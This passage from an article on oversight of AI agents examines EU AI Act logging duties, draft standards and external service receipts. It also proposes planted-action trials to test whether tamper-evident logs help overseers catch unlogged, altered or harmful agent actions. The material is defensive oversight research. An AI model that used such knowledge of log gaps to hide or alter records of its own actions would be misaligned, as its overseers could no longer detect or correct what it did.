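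Article 12 doesn't mention tamper evidence, signatures or outside custodians. Nothing in its wording rules out a log that the operator can edit.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers have a similar duty, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

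None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that books flights probably isn't high-risk, so these rules wouldn't help the customer with the business-class ticket.

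Technical standards may turn out stricter than the Act. Companies that follow a standard the EU has formally recognised are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that neither the European nor the international standard for AI logging was final in June. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), contains a clause on log protection and privacy. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, six months before the first logging duties apply.

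According to a December 2025 summary by VDE, a German technology association, the international draft calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs, and requires anyone who receives them to protect their integrity. Such controls limit who can change a log, but they don't let an outsider discover that an authorised employee changed it.

Figuera hopes regulators will specify a receipt format and so give services a reason to adopt one. Article 12 is a weak basis for this because it applies to the high-risk AI system, while Sello needs whichever service the agent calls to cooperate. The file-sharing service in the example would have no duty to issue a receipt. Figuera also suggests that payment systems could settle only transactions that have receipts, or that customers might pay more to services that issue them. The payment rule seems more promising because it would give services an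 immediate reason to take part, but it wouldn't cover calls that involve no payment.

### Trials with planted actions

An operator could test whether these logs improve oversight by having a trusted team plant actions among its agents' ordinary work. Some would have no log entry, some would have a false or altered entry, and some would be harmful but accurately logged. Three groups of overseers would then look for the planted actions, one using ordinary logs, one using tamper-evident logs, and one using tamper-evident logs plus receipts from outside services. The operator would measure how many planted actions each group found, how long it took, and how many false alarms it raised.

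If the groups did equally well on altered entries, tamper evidence would add little to a company's supervision of its own agents. If only the group with receipts found the unlogged actions, there would be a strong case for making services issue receipts. If every group missed most of the harmful actions that the logs recorded accurately, the operator should spend money on better review before better cryptography.

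Investigators of real agent failures could add to this evidence by reporting whether the important log entry existed, whether anyone had altered it, and how long it had gone unread. Cloudflare published such a timeline for the 1.1.1.1 certificates. A few dozen such reports on agents would show whether missing, altered or unread entries are the most common problem. For disputes between companies, the best evidence would be how often the losing side accepted a signed record that went against it.
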